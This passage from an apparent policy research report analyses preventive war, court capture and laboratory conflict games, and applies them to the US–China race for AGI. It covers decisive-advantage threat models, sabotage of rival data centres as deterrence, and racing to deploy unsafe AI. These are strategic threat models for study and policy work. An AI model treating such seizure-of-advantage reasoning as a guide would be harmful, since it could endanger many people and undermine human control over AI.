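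| Whether its rival is arming | Stronger, especially if war is cheap | Both sides can see military effort |
| How close a known programme is to success | Weaker at first | A long delay, or evidence of a breakthrough |
| What its rival would do with more power | Stronger | Limited containment makes friendly signals believable |

A country can be uncertain about several things at once, and the kinds of uncertainty that encourage attack may outweigh the rest. Suppose the United States thinks the race is even unless China has a secret programme, in which case its own chance of winning is only 20%. Attacking offers an even chance of 5,000 units either way. The United States should then attack if it thinks the secret programme is more than about 13% likely. China may have the same suspicion about the United States. Even if neither has a secret programme and the race is even, each may believe that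 it has fallen behind and would do better to attack.

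## Rulers who might lose office: evidence from courts and laboratory games

A government that may lose the next election can set up protections for whoever ends up in opposition, or it can tighten its grip to stay in power. Governments face this choice at every close election, so researchers can count how often they choose each option. Courts are useful to study because they can serve either purpose. They can protect the losing side if they are independent, or help the government win if it controls them.

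### Courts that protect the loser

Much of Ginsburg's evidence for the insurance theory, which predicts weaker courts where one party dominates, comes from East Asia. *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies* describes how powerful constitutional courts emerged there as authoritarian rule gave way to democracy from the mid-1980s. In Taiwan and Mongolia, the old ruling parties remained dominant during the transition, and Ginsburg (2009), in *Rule by Law or Rule of Law?*, finds that they kept substantial influence over the new courts. He contrasts these cases with South Korea, where no party dominated when military-backed rule ended and the winner of the 1987 presidential election took little more than a third of the vote.

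Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for about seven decades with a subordinate judiciary. In 1994 President Ernesto Zedillo introduced reforms that made the courts more independent and let the Supreme Court check the president and the party. Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that PRI politicians did this to protect themselves in case they lost power. They could no longer control election results in some states and towns, and they no longer felt sure of winning nationally. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000.

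Inclán Oseguera (2009), in *Judicial Reform in Mexico*, offers another explanation. The Supreme Court was discredited and elections were becoming competitive, so the reformers needed to make their own rule look legitimate. Both explanations predict reform as competition grows, so the timing of the reform can't distinguish them. They differ in what the party needs from the court, because insurance requires it to stay independent after the vote, while legitimacy requires it to look independent beforehand.

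In a study of 159 countries that supports the theory, Matthew Stephenson found that independent courts last only where politics is competitive, as reported in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (Aydin 2013).

### Courts that keep the government in office

The political scientist Maria Popova found that courts in the early 2000s were less free in Ukraine than in Russia. Insurance theory predicts the reverse, because Ukraine's rulers faced a real chance of losing power while Russia's were almost certain to keep it.

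In *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts*, Popova examined 800 defamation suits against media outlets and 252 disputes over who could stand for parliament. She compared the win rates of litigants allied with the government and everyone else, after adjusting for other differences between them. The larger the allies' advantage, the more dependent the courts. She applied this measure to the parliamentary campaigns of 2002 in Ukraine and 2003 in Russia, starting from all of the roughly 6,100 district candidates so that she could also see who stayed out of court. The two countries' election laws were very similar, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in win rates.

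Equal win rates would not have shown that the courts were fair, because pro-government candidates often broke the rules by using public office to campaign. University rectors, for example, allegedly threatened to evict students from their dormitories if the pro-government candidate did not come first at the dormitory polling station. Honest courts should therefore have ruled against pro-government candidates more often than against others. The courts did not do so in either country, and the bias in favour of the government was larger in Ukraine.

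Popova attributes this to what she calls strategic pressure. A close race makes a friendly court more useful to the government, because removing one rival from the ballot may decide a seat. It also gives the government reason to fix more cases, including minor ones that would weaken an opponent or show potential supporters that the government is still strong. In a new democracy, she argues, a close race does not make judges any harder to pressure. They could resist if they all acted together, but a judge who resists alone takes a large risk.

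A businessman whom Popova interviewed was a serious contender for a Ukrainian seat in 2002 until the authorities struck him off the ballot two weeks before the vote. He said the local judge refused his money because a higher court would only reverse the ruling. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal less than a day before voting began. This is one man's account, but it illustrates how pressure at the top of the court system can make honesty in the lower courts pointless.

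A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes. Competition did eventually produce one striking act of judicial independence in December 2004, when Ukraine's Supreme Court threw out the official result of a presidential election, which had named the government's chosen successor as the winner. Popova attributes the court's brief strength to the mass protests of the time. Politics stayed competitive afterwards, and the new incumbents kept pressuring the courts. A Ukrainian ruler in 2003 would have had little reason to expect that leaving the courts alone would secure their protection later.

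### Comparisons across many countries

If both accounts are right about their own cases, the effect of competition should depend on the type of regime. Aydin tested this on 97 democracies, using averages for 2000 to 2008. Judicial independence was measured by a World Economic Forum survey in which experts rated their own countries, here on a scale from 0 to 10. Competition is high when the largest party or bloc has only a few more seats than the second largest. Democratic quality was measured only by civil liberties such as free expression, because elections and the rule of law would have overlapped with the measures of competition and judicial independence.

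In a hypothetical country with weak liberties (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), predicted judicial independence falls from about 6 to 2 as competition goes from its lowest to its highest level. With strong liberties (0.9), it rises from about 4 to 7. The harmful effect is statistically significant when the liberties score is below 0.3, and the helpful effect when it is above 0.8, with no clear effect in between. Formal constitutional guarantees, such as protected salaries for judges, did not significantly predict how independent the courts actually were.

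Most of the 97 countries scored well on liberties, and only 13 had competition below the middle of the scale, so the steep fall in the weakest democracies rests on few cases. Nine-year averages also cannot show whether courts change as elections tighten, and Aydin cannot rule out that independent courts affect competition instead. But Popova, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*, reports the same reversal using different data on both competition and the rule of law. Competition hinders independent courts in new democracies, and the relationship gradually reverses as democracies mature.

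Epperly (2012) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*. He reasons that insurance should matter most where losing is most dangerous, and a defeated autocrat has much more to fear than a defeated prime minister. In four decades of data, he finds that non-democracies with more political competition have more independent courts, and that the effect is larger than in democracies. He finds the same in 15 years of data on 27 countries in the postcommunist region, on which Popova based her theory.

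Epperly also tested an assumption made by earlier insurance theorists, that independent courts protect leaders after they leave office. He shows that among leaders who left office between 1960 and 2000, those in countries with more independent courts were more likely to escape punishment, whatever the country's level of democracy or wealth. This is important evidence, but the courts may not explain the whole difference. Countries where politicians tolerate one another may be more likely both to have independent courts and to leave former leaders unpunished.

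The findings may conflict partly because Popova looked at cases that help decide who holds power, while Epperly's measures describe a country's judiciary as a whole. A ruler could gain a reputation for leaving judges free to settle commercial disputes while still controlling who gets on the ballot. The samples also overlap, because Aydin includes any country with contested elections. The lowest-scoring of these is Cameroon, which many researchers would class as an autocracy.

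### Why the fear of losing can favour either choice

A simple calculation made for this report shows how a closer race could lead a ruler either to leave the courts independent or to capture them. Suppose he values staying in office at 10, and losing it at −10 if the winner takes revenge through the courts. Independent courts may protect him after a defeat. Capturing them makes him less likely to lose but leaves him unprotected if he does.

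| | Share of defeats a captured court prevents | Chance that an independent court protects a loser | Gain from capture with a 10% risk of defeat | Gain from capture with a 50% risk of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established democracy | 10% | 90% | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| New democracy | 50% | 30% | +0.7 | +3.5 |

The ruler of the new democracy has an even chance of losing office. If he captures the courts, his risk falls to 25%, so he can expect 7.5 from office minus 2.5 from revenge, or 5. If he leaves them independent, he can expect only 1.5, because he keeps office half the time and suffers revenge after 70% of his defeats.

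In this example, a closer race magnifies whichever motive is already stronger, which would produce the opposite slopes that Aydin found. If capture also carried a fixed penalty of 1, perhaps from public anger, a ruler in the new democracy would capture the courts only if threatened. That resembles Popova's contrast between Russia and Ukraine.

Similarly, when defeat becomes more dangerous, rulers have more reason to favor independent courts if those courts are more likely to protect a loser than captured courts are to prevent the loss. Otherwise, they have more reason to capture the courts. Epperly is surely right that defeated autocrats have more to fear, but whether this makes them want independent courts as insurance depends on whether they expect the next ruler to respect those courts.

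A captured court can do more harm to parties that depend on one leader. Aydin, drawing on Popova, points out that many parties in new democracies are vehicles for a single leader and have few local branches. One ruling against the leader can destroy such a party, whereas an established party would find another candidate. Public anger at court capture also varies. When critics asked President Carlos Menem of Argentina about his control of the Supreme Court, he asked why he should be the first president in fifty years not to have his own. President Lucio Gutiérrez of Ecuador apparently misjudged how much the public would accept. In 2004, he and his allies replaced 27 of the Supreme Court's 31 judges. Riots followed after the new judges dropped charges against two former presidents, and Congress removed him from office.

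The example covers only one election. Rulers who expect to compete for decades will be in opposition several times and have more reason to keep a working court. Popova thinks politicians in new regimes usually think less far ahead, either because they may soon be out of politics or because they hope to stay in office indefinitely by manipulating the system. The PRI, after seventy years in power, could reasonably expect to survive a defeat and return, which it did in 2012.

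### Laboratory games in which power shifts

In laboratory games, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as how safe losers are or how patient rulers are, which they can't do with a real event like the Ukrainian election. The players are usually students playing for small sums of money. The games test the logic of preventive war, which Powell also applies to coups.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a two-stage game between a rising player and a declining player. In each stage, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or attacks. An attack ends the game. The winner takes all 20 tokens, including any shared out earlier, and each player loses 5 tokens for fighting. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

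Attacking at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5, or 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so a declining player who cares only about average earnings should always attack. In all, 470 students played 20 rounds each of one of seven versions:

| Version of the game | Prediction | Declining players who attacked in the first stage |
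|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% |
| Declining side starts with a 70% chance of winning | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising side can bind itself to a second offer | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players chat before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles throughout | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs each side 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 token | War | 71.8% |

The effects are in the directions the theory predicts, but much smaller. In the basic game, announcing a generous second offer made no difference unless the promise was binding, as the commitment problem implies. Binding promises helped only somewhat, partly because in 42% of cases the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that an attack was worth. Partners attacked about 60% of the time after these low promises, and 32% of the time after promises of at least 11.

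Chatting reduced attacks by more than binding promises did, which the theory cannot explain. Players seem to have used the chat to agree on an equal split. After a first-stage offer of 5 tokens, which can lead to an even split only if the rising player later gives another 5, declining players attacked 31% of the time if they had chatted and 66% if they had not. Fairness also mattered when war was costly. An offer of 7 tokens should have been enough to keep the peace, but many declining players insisted on 10. When they were offered 10, fewer than 8% attacked.

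In the basic game, attacking was worth only one token (about 3 US cents) more than accepting the best possible first offer. Unsurprisingly, many students gave that up for a guaranteed payment. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing millions of lives. The difference in attack rates between versions is better evidence than the rate in any one version, and we can infer almost nothing from a rate of 57% about how often governments would strike.

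Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), varied how long players could expect the game to last. One player's chance of winning a fight jumps from 30% to 70% after the first period and stays there, while the other player's falls accordingly. After each period the game continues with a probability of either 70% or 30%, so it lasts 3.3 or 1.4 periods on average. In the longer game, the declining player can expect about 2.1 periods' worth of the prize from attacking immediately and at most 1.6 from peace. In the shorter game, an immediate attack is worth 0.8 and peace up to 1.1.

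Tingley ran each version with 36 students, who earned about $17 to $24 for an hour. Once they had some experience, declining players attacked 63% of the time in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one, a difference that could be chance. When they had been offered at least 70% of the first period's prize, the rates were 61% and 35%, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Overall attack rates showed no such gap the first time through, when the students were still learning the game. Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond in the opposite direction, and experienced leaders might understand the incentives sooner. That is plausible, but the game leaves out the voters, generals and allies whom leaders also answer to.

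Looking further ahead made these players more aggressive, whereas in the theory of courts it makes rulers more willing to protect losers. A party that loses an election may win the next one, so rivals who expect to take turns in power have reason to insure themselves against defeat. Tingley's declining player never recovers, so looking ahead gives it a reason to attack. A contest for lasting dominance through AI would be closer to Tingley's game, because a loss would be permanent.

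His players and those in Nanjing knew which of them was rising before they made or answered an offer. The experiments therefore test what people do once they know who is rising. They cannot show whether the same students would have agreed to share if they could have set binding rules before learning their roles.

### Laboratory games with a first strike

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied fear between equals with a game in which two anonymous players each receive 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds in which either may press a button. If neither does, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back.

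When both players had a working button, almost half pressed it. Players who had the only working button had nothing to fear, and just 1 of 26 pressed it, though they could still have attacked out of spite or to finish ahead of their partner. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game in which a player could wipe out an opponent's accumulated earnings. They also found no sign of pure nastiness, but a strong fear of it.

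The button game has the same structure as the stag hunt, so a similar calculation shows how likely an attack must be before attacking first is the better choice. Attacking someone who would have waited costs 100 yen. Waiting when the other player attacks costs 450 yen on average, if each player is equally likely to be faster when both attack. Attacking is therefore better when the other player is more than 18% likely to attack. Almost half of the players did attack, so a player who had known the true rate would have earned more by attacking. The players had no reason to harm one another, but enough of them attacked out of fear to justify that fear.

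Two later experiments used different stakes. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, gave 399 students in Japan 500 yen each for the game. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, gave 176 students 1,000 yen each. The thresholds below are calculated in the same way.

| Experiment | Loss from being struck | Suspicion at which striking pays | Players who struck |
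|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| 2016, one against one | 400 of 500 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 500 of 1,000 yen | 33% | 19% |

In 2017 the fear was mistaken, because a player facing a 19% risk would have done better to wait. Players struck about twice as often in 2016 as in 2017, even though striking in 2016 required more suspicion to be worthwhile. They may have been more frightened in 2016 because they stood to lose four-fifths of their money instead of half. Different student pools and procedures could also explain some of the gap.

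In the 2017 experiment, dividing the players into groups by which painter they preferred had no effect on how often they struck, though a real history of conflict might well have had one. The players could also do little to reassure each other, because they couldn't send a message, inspect the other side or disable their own button. The experiments show that fear alone can produce attacks under those conditions, with about a dollar at stake in striking first. They are much weaker evidence about governments that have years to build warning systems and negotiate.

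Governments also decide in groups. In the 2016 experiment, some players were teams of three who had five minutes to discuss the decision. Teams struck other teams about as often as individuals struck each other, but they struck lone individuals about twice as often. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the teams felt exposed, because a successful strike by one person would cost the three members 1,200 yen in total. The teams may also have expected a lone opponent to panic and strike first, but individuals facing a team struck no more often than individuals facing each other.

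## Would a state attack to stop or keep a lead in AI?

While the students in these experiments risked a few dollars, a government that attacked a rival's AI programme would risk war, which for the United States and China could mean nuclear war. Whether either country would take that risk depends largely on how much it expects AI to change the balance of power.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

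*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence must, by their own assumptions, expect the race to bring a serious danger of war. These people assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper does not defend either assumption.

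Nuclear weapons protect a state because it can retaliate even in a war it is losing. The United States might defeat China in an all-out war, but only with losses it would not accept, such as the destruction of a major American city. If superintelligence could plausibly disable China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence.

A full-scale war would be as bad for China as losing the race, so Katzke and Futerman expect it to consider a smaller attack. It could target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons, or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. China might bet that Washington would hold back, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. A non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely because it looks safer.

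Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a country could race without much risk of war. First, its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then it would have nobody to race against. Second, it might keep its project secret, but energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity would probably reveal it. Third, its rivals might still expect to win the race. These rivals would be behind the veil of uncertainty and would hold back for the same reason as the states with even odds in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman don't find this very reassuring, because two sides that close together would put almost everything into speed and have no time left for safety.

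They also describe a dilemma about spying. A rival that can steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can keep up cheaply and has less need to attack. Shutting out spies takes away this peaceful way of catching up. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in a few guarded sites, which a single strike could destroy. Better protection against theft could therefore make an attack more tempting and easier, unless the developer also spreads out and hardens its facilities.

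As further evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the AI race in which the runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict. The game's designers think a state that is behind would feel justified in attacking if no treaty guaranteed its autonomy. Players lose nothing when a simulated war goes badly, so the game is better evidence that informed people find the argument for attacking convincing than that governments would act on it.

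These arguments depend on demanding assumptions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a decisive advantage would require a very rapid leap in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. But if nobody saw the leap coming, rivals would have no time to attack. War is most likely if the shift is fast enough to be decisive but visible early enough to stop, for instance because a rival has to build enormous data centres first.

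### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through "mutually assured AI malfunction", which they model on nuclear deterrence. Under this arrangement, a state would not make an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

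Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument that great powers would use force to stop a rival from developing superintelligence alone, because they would fear for their survival. They could launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or strike the computing and energy infrastructure that the most advanced AI needs. Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, say that physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary, but that some leaders may consider them if milder measures fail. In dire circumstances, states might turn to wider hostilities or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

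This scheme is attractive because it requires very little trust. A treaty to share the gains depends on the winner keeping its word once nobody can punish it, whereas sabotage happens before there is a winner. The logic resembles Debs and Monteiro's finding that no state starts a dangerous weapons programme if rivals can see it and would attack before it was finished. But that finding holds only if states can't arm in secret and an attack would work.

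Critics doubt that a state could track a rival's AI progress reliably or destroy enough targets to stop it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal, and Mazarr discussed its problems again in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

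A supporter of the proposal could reply that sabotaging a few important training runs might be enough to erase the leader's advantage. It seems plausible that this would work for a while, but the victim would rebuild with better defences, and the attacker would have to keep succeeding.

The lack of a clear threshold is harder to overcome. Deterrence works best when both sides know what will trigger an attack. If China thought the United States would tolerate one more generation of AI models, and the United States had already decided not to, the threat of attack could lead to war instead of preventing it.

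### Why believing in a decisive advantage is enough

A government deciding whether to attack can rely only on its beliefs about the rival's project, as Karl Mueller stresses in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even if no AI system could ever disarm a nuclear power, the fear that a rival was about to build one that could might lead to a preventive attack. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state with this fear might feel compelled to strike first.

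Foreign governments can find reasons to fear a rival's lead in AI in what prominent people in the field have published. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects predictions of a decisive advantage, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman quote a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Aschenbrenner and Amodei were trying to persuade readers in democracies, but Chinese officials can also read what they wrote.

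Reassurance may not undo the damage. Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This was only one exercise and was not about AI, but the teams ran into the difficulty Butterfield described, in which a government knows it means no harm and cannot see why its rival is alarmed.

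### Why war may still be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash assessed the danger more systematically in a paper they have since revised as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

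- what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how effective the available ways of preventing it would be
- how much they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that would leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and also thinks that using force to stop its decline would be worthwhile. If a government attacked only when all four variables looked alarming, and each had a 40% chance of looking alarming, it would attack less than 3% of the time. That figure assumes the variables are independent, which they are not. A leader who expects AGI to bring explosive growth will probably also expect the winner's advantage to last, and Burdette and Demelash think the odds of an attack are highest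 when leaders believe both.

They also think slow adoption would reduce the danger. If AGI takes years to spread through a country's economy and armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly argues that the country that builds AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail.

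Fearon goes further in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI will not give anyone a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are very complicated, and nobody could test a plan for either under real conditions. The rival can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a rival that still had nuclear weapons.

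If Fearon is right, a state that might lose the AI race has less reason to attack, because it would keep its independence even if it lost. Attacking would also be more dangerous, because its rival could still retaliate.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone can know this. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not show that any system could disarm a nuclear power. Fearon identifies specific obstacles, and his argument is persuasive for the systems that governments can now foresee. Leaders who have not heard it or do not believe it might still attack.

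### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They reached the same conclusion in their earlier working paper, which used the term "preventive war". The revised version uses "preventive attacks", which fits a monopolist that might try something short of war.

The finding is surprising if you consider only what each side has to lose. In the treaty example, the winner holds 10,000 units and has a utility of 4. If its rival also acquired AGI and they had to share equally, the winner's utility would fall to 3.7. A state that fears losing the race expects to fall from 10 units to 1, which lowers its utility from 1 to 0, more than three times the winner's loss.

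This difference affects how much risk of general war each state would accept. Suppose an attack might start a general war that leaves the attacker with a tenth of a unit, and otherwise has a 90% chance of permanently stopping the rival. Suppose also that both states are sure what will happen if they do nothing. The state that is losing the race should then attack if it puts the risk of general war below about 47%, while the monopolist should attack only if it puts that risk below about 5%.

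A state with a monopoly on AGI is probably better able to attack than a state trying to prevent one. It knows that AGI works, whereas the other state has to act on a forecast. It may also have better cyber weapons and stronger conventional forces, which would make its attack more likely to succeed and less likely to end in disaster.

The leading state would have a stronger motive to attack if it expected the newcomer to overtake it and leave it with 1 unit. It should then accept a risk of general war of up to 78%, so its decision depends heavily on whether it thinks conflict is inevitable. States do not always act on such fears. The United States, for example, let its monopoly on nuclear weapons lapse.

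If Burdette and Demelash are right, an AI monopolist knows it is ahead and attacks because its lead is about to shrink. It is like Powell's declining side, even though it is the strongest state in the world, and its attack would also be a form of entrenchment. The usual account of seizure, in which rivals attack because they do not know who will end up ahead, would then be wrong about the timing.

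The years before anyone has AGI may therefore be safer than the case for striking first implies, and a better time to negotiate. But an agreement that only banned sabotage until somebody built AGI would expire just when the danger increased. The agreement would also have to limit what the winner may do to countries that are still trying to catch up. Without that limit, a state that is falling behind has one more reason to attack early, because the winner may later use force to keep it behind.

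### Power that nobody can count

Governments can count planes and missiles, but AI is much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Cyberattacks make this worse because a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

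Bas and Schub found that uncertainty about who would win a war usually makes states cautious. This is compatible with Schub's warning about overconfidence, because leaders must know that their estimates are poor before uncertainty can make them cautious. If two governments each trusted a flattering assessment of their own AI, both would be overconfident in the way Schub describes.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because both sides would share expectations. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security.

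Another risk of Kreps's remedy, more transparency, is that it could show one side beyond doubt that it was losing. That side would then have the strongest motive to strike. Bas and Coe found that a state often puts off an attack when it cannot tell how close a known rival programme is to success. More transparency would still have the real benefit of removing the suspicion of hidden programmes.

Disbelief may also keep governments from attacking. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency may lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes preventive war less likely. Either country seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like a harmless commercial activity.

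Rendall and colleagues expect some kinds of evidence to end this restraint. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They argue that an early stage of one may already be under way, because AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering.

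Washington and Beijing view the AI race differently. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though China's AI community does not focus on it as Silicon Valley's does. A Chinese government that cares less about AGI has less reason to attack an American project. But if it changed its mind only when the United States was close to building AGI, it would have little time to try anything except force.

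The race could also contribute to a war that begins over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Historians might never agree whether such a war was an attack on a rival's AI programme.

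### The facts that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement depends on a few estimates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a state holding 10 units is behind in the race. It thinks that, with probability b, its rival's project will give the rival a decisive advantage and leave the state with 1 unit. Otherwise, the state will keep its 10 units.

If it attacks, there is a probability e of a general war that leaves it with a tenth of a unit. If the attack stays limited, it has a probability s of stopping the project for good, and otherwise the threat remains as it was. With logarithmic utility, a general war costs the state 2 and losing the race costs it 1. It should attack if:

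b × [1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)] > 2e

| Chance that a limited attack stops the project (s) | Chance of general war (e) | How likely a decisive advantage must seem (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | More than 12% |
| 80% | 10% | More than 24% |
| 80% | 30% | More than 70% |
| 30% | 10% | More than 54% |
| 30% | 30% | No belief is strong enough |

In this calculation, a government decides whether to attack using its own estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage, even if that estimate is wrong. In the case where the threshold is 24%, a government that puts the chance at 25% will attack even if such an advantage is impossible. This is the strongest point in favour of those who fear a war, because they could be wrong about superintelligence and the danger would remain as long as leaders might come to think it could give a decisive advantage.

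The 24% threshold also depends on the size of the shift. If the state stood to lose half its resources from the rival's success, instead of nine-tenths, the threshold would rise to about 81%. Slow adoption has a similar effect, because a state that expects to recover has less to lose. Nuclear weapons should too, if Fearon is right that they limit how far the loser can fall.

Mazarr questions whether an attack would work. If the chance of stopping the project is 30% instead of 80%, the same 10% risk of general war is worth taking only when a decisive advantage seems more likely than not. The risk of escalation has an even larger effect, and it is probably the estimate governments know least about. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might persuade itself that a limited attack would stay limited, while Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either side taking that risk under present conditions.

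Governments can change some of these numbers. Burdette and Demelash suggest that if AGI depends on enormous computing facilities, states should build data centres that are dispersed, hardened and able to replace one another. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

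Resilience has an advantage over threats of retaliation because measures such as hardening data centres are useful whoever the attacker is. As Mueller points out, the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination may not be able to tell who was responsible, and it cannot credibly threaten to punish an unknown attacker.

But resilience weakens the threat of mutual sabotage, which can deter a race only if both countries' AI projects stay vulnerable. A leader with well-protected data centres would be safer from attack but also freer to pull ahead. That may be acceptable if a lead in AI falls short of dominance, as Fearon expects. If the lead would be decisive, a rival might attack before the new defences were finished.

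Better information could also change these estimates in either direction. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. The exercise might convince American officials that an attack would fail. But if Chinese officials learned of the exercise, they might conclude that the United States was planning an attack.

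## Racing and entrenching an early lead in AI

A government unwilling to bomb a rival's data centre may still release a dangerous AI system to stop the rival from releasing one first. Tan (2026) models this way of seizing power early in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and finds that two rational states may each rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

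### Deploying early at an expected loss

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state receives a share S. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the winner shares none of it. The leader loses 5 by deploying its system, which has an 85% chance of being safe. If the system is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and each state loses 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 85 − 150 − 5, or −70. The follower's is −150, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, at an expected loss of 70, than let its rival do so.

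If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both payoffs would fall by 1,350 and leading would still be better by 80, because the expected damage is the same in both formulas. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

A state prefers to lead once the prize exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]. But deployment is worth its risks to the leader only once the prize exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the second value and leaving the first where it was:

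| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | Prize above which states race | Prize above which the leader expects to gain | Share of the prize that stops the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 19% |
| 100 | 5.9 | 23.5 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 182 | 49% |

The middle columns assume that the winner shares nothing. The last column uses Tan's formula for the follower's share, (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D]. A share of this size removes the incentive to deploy first whenever the prize is too small to justify the combined risk to both states. The share approaches but never exceeds one half as the catastrophe gets worse. The even split in Forethought's treaty would therefore both insure the loser and remove the reason to cut corners on safety.

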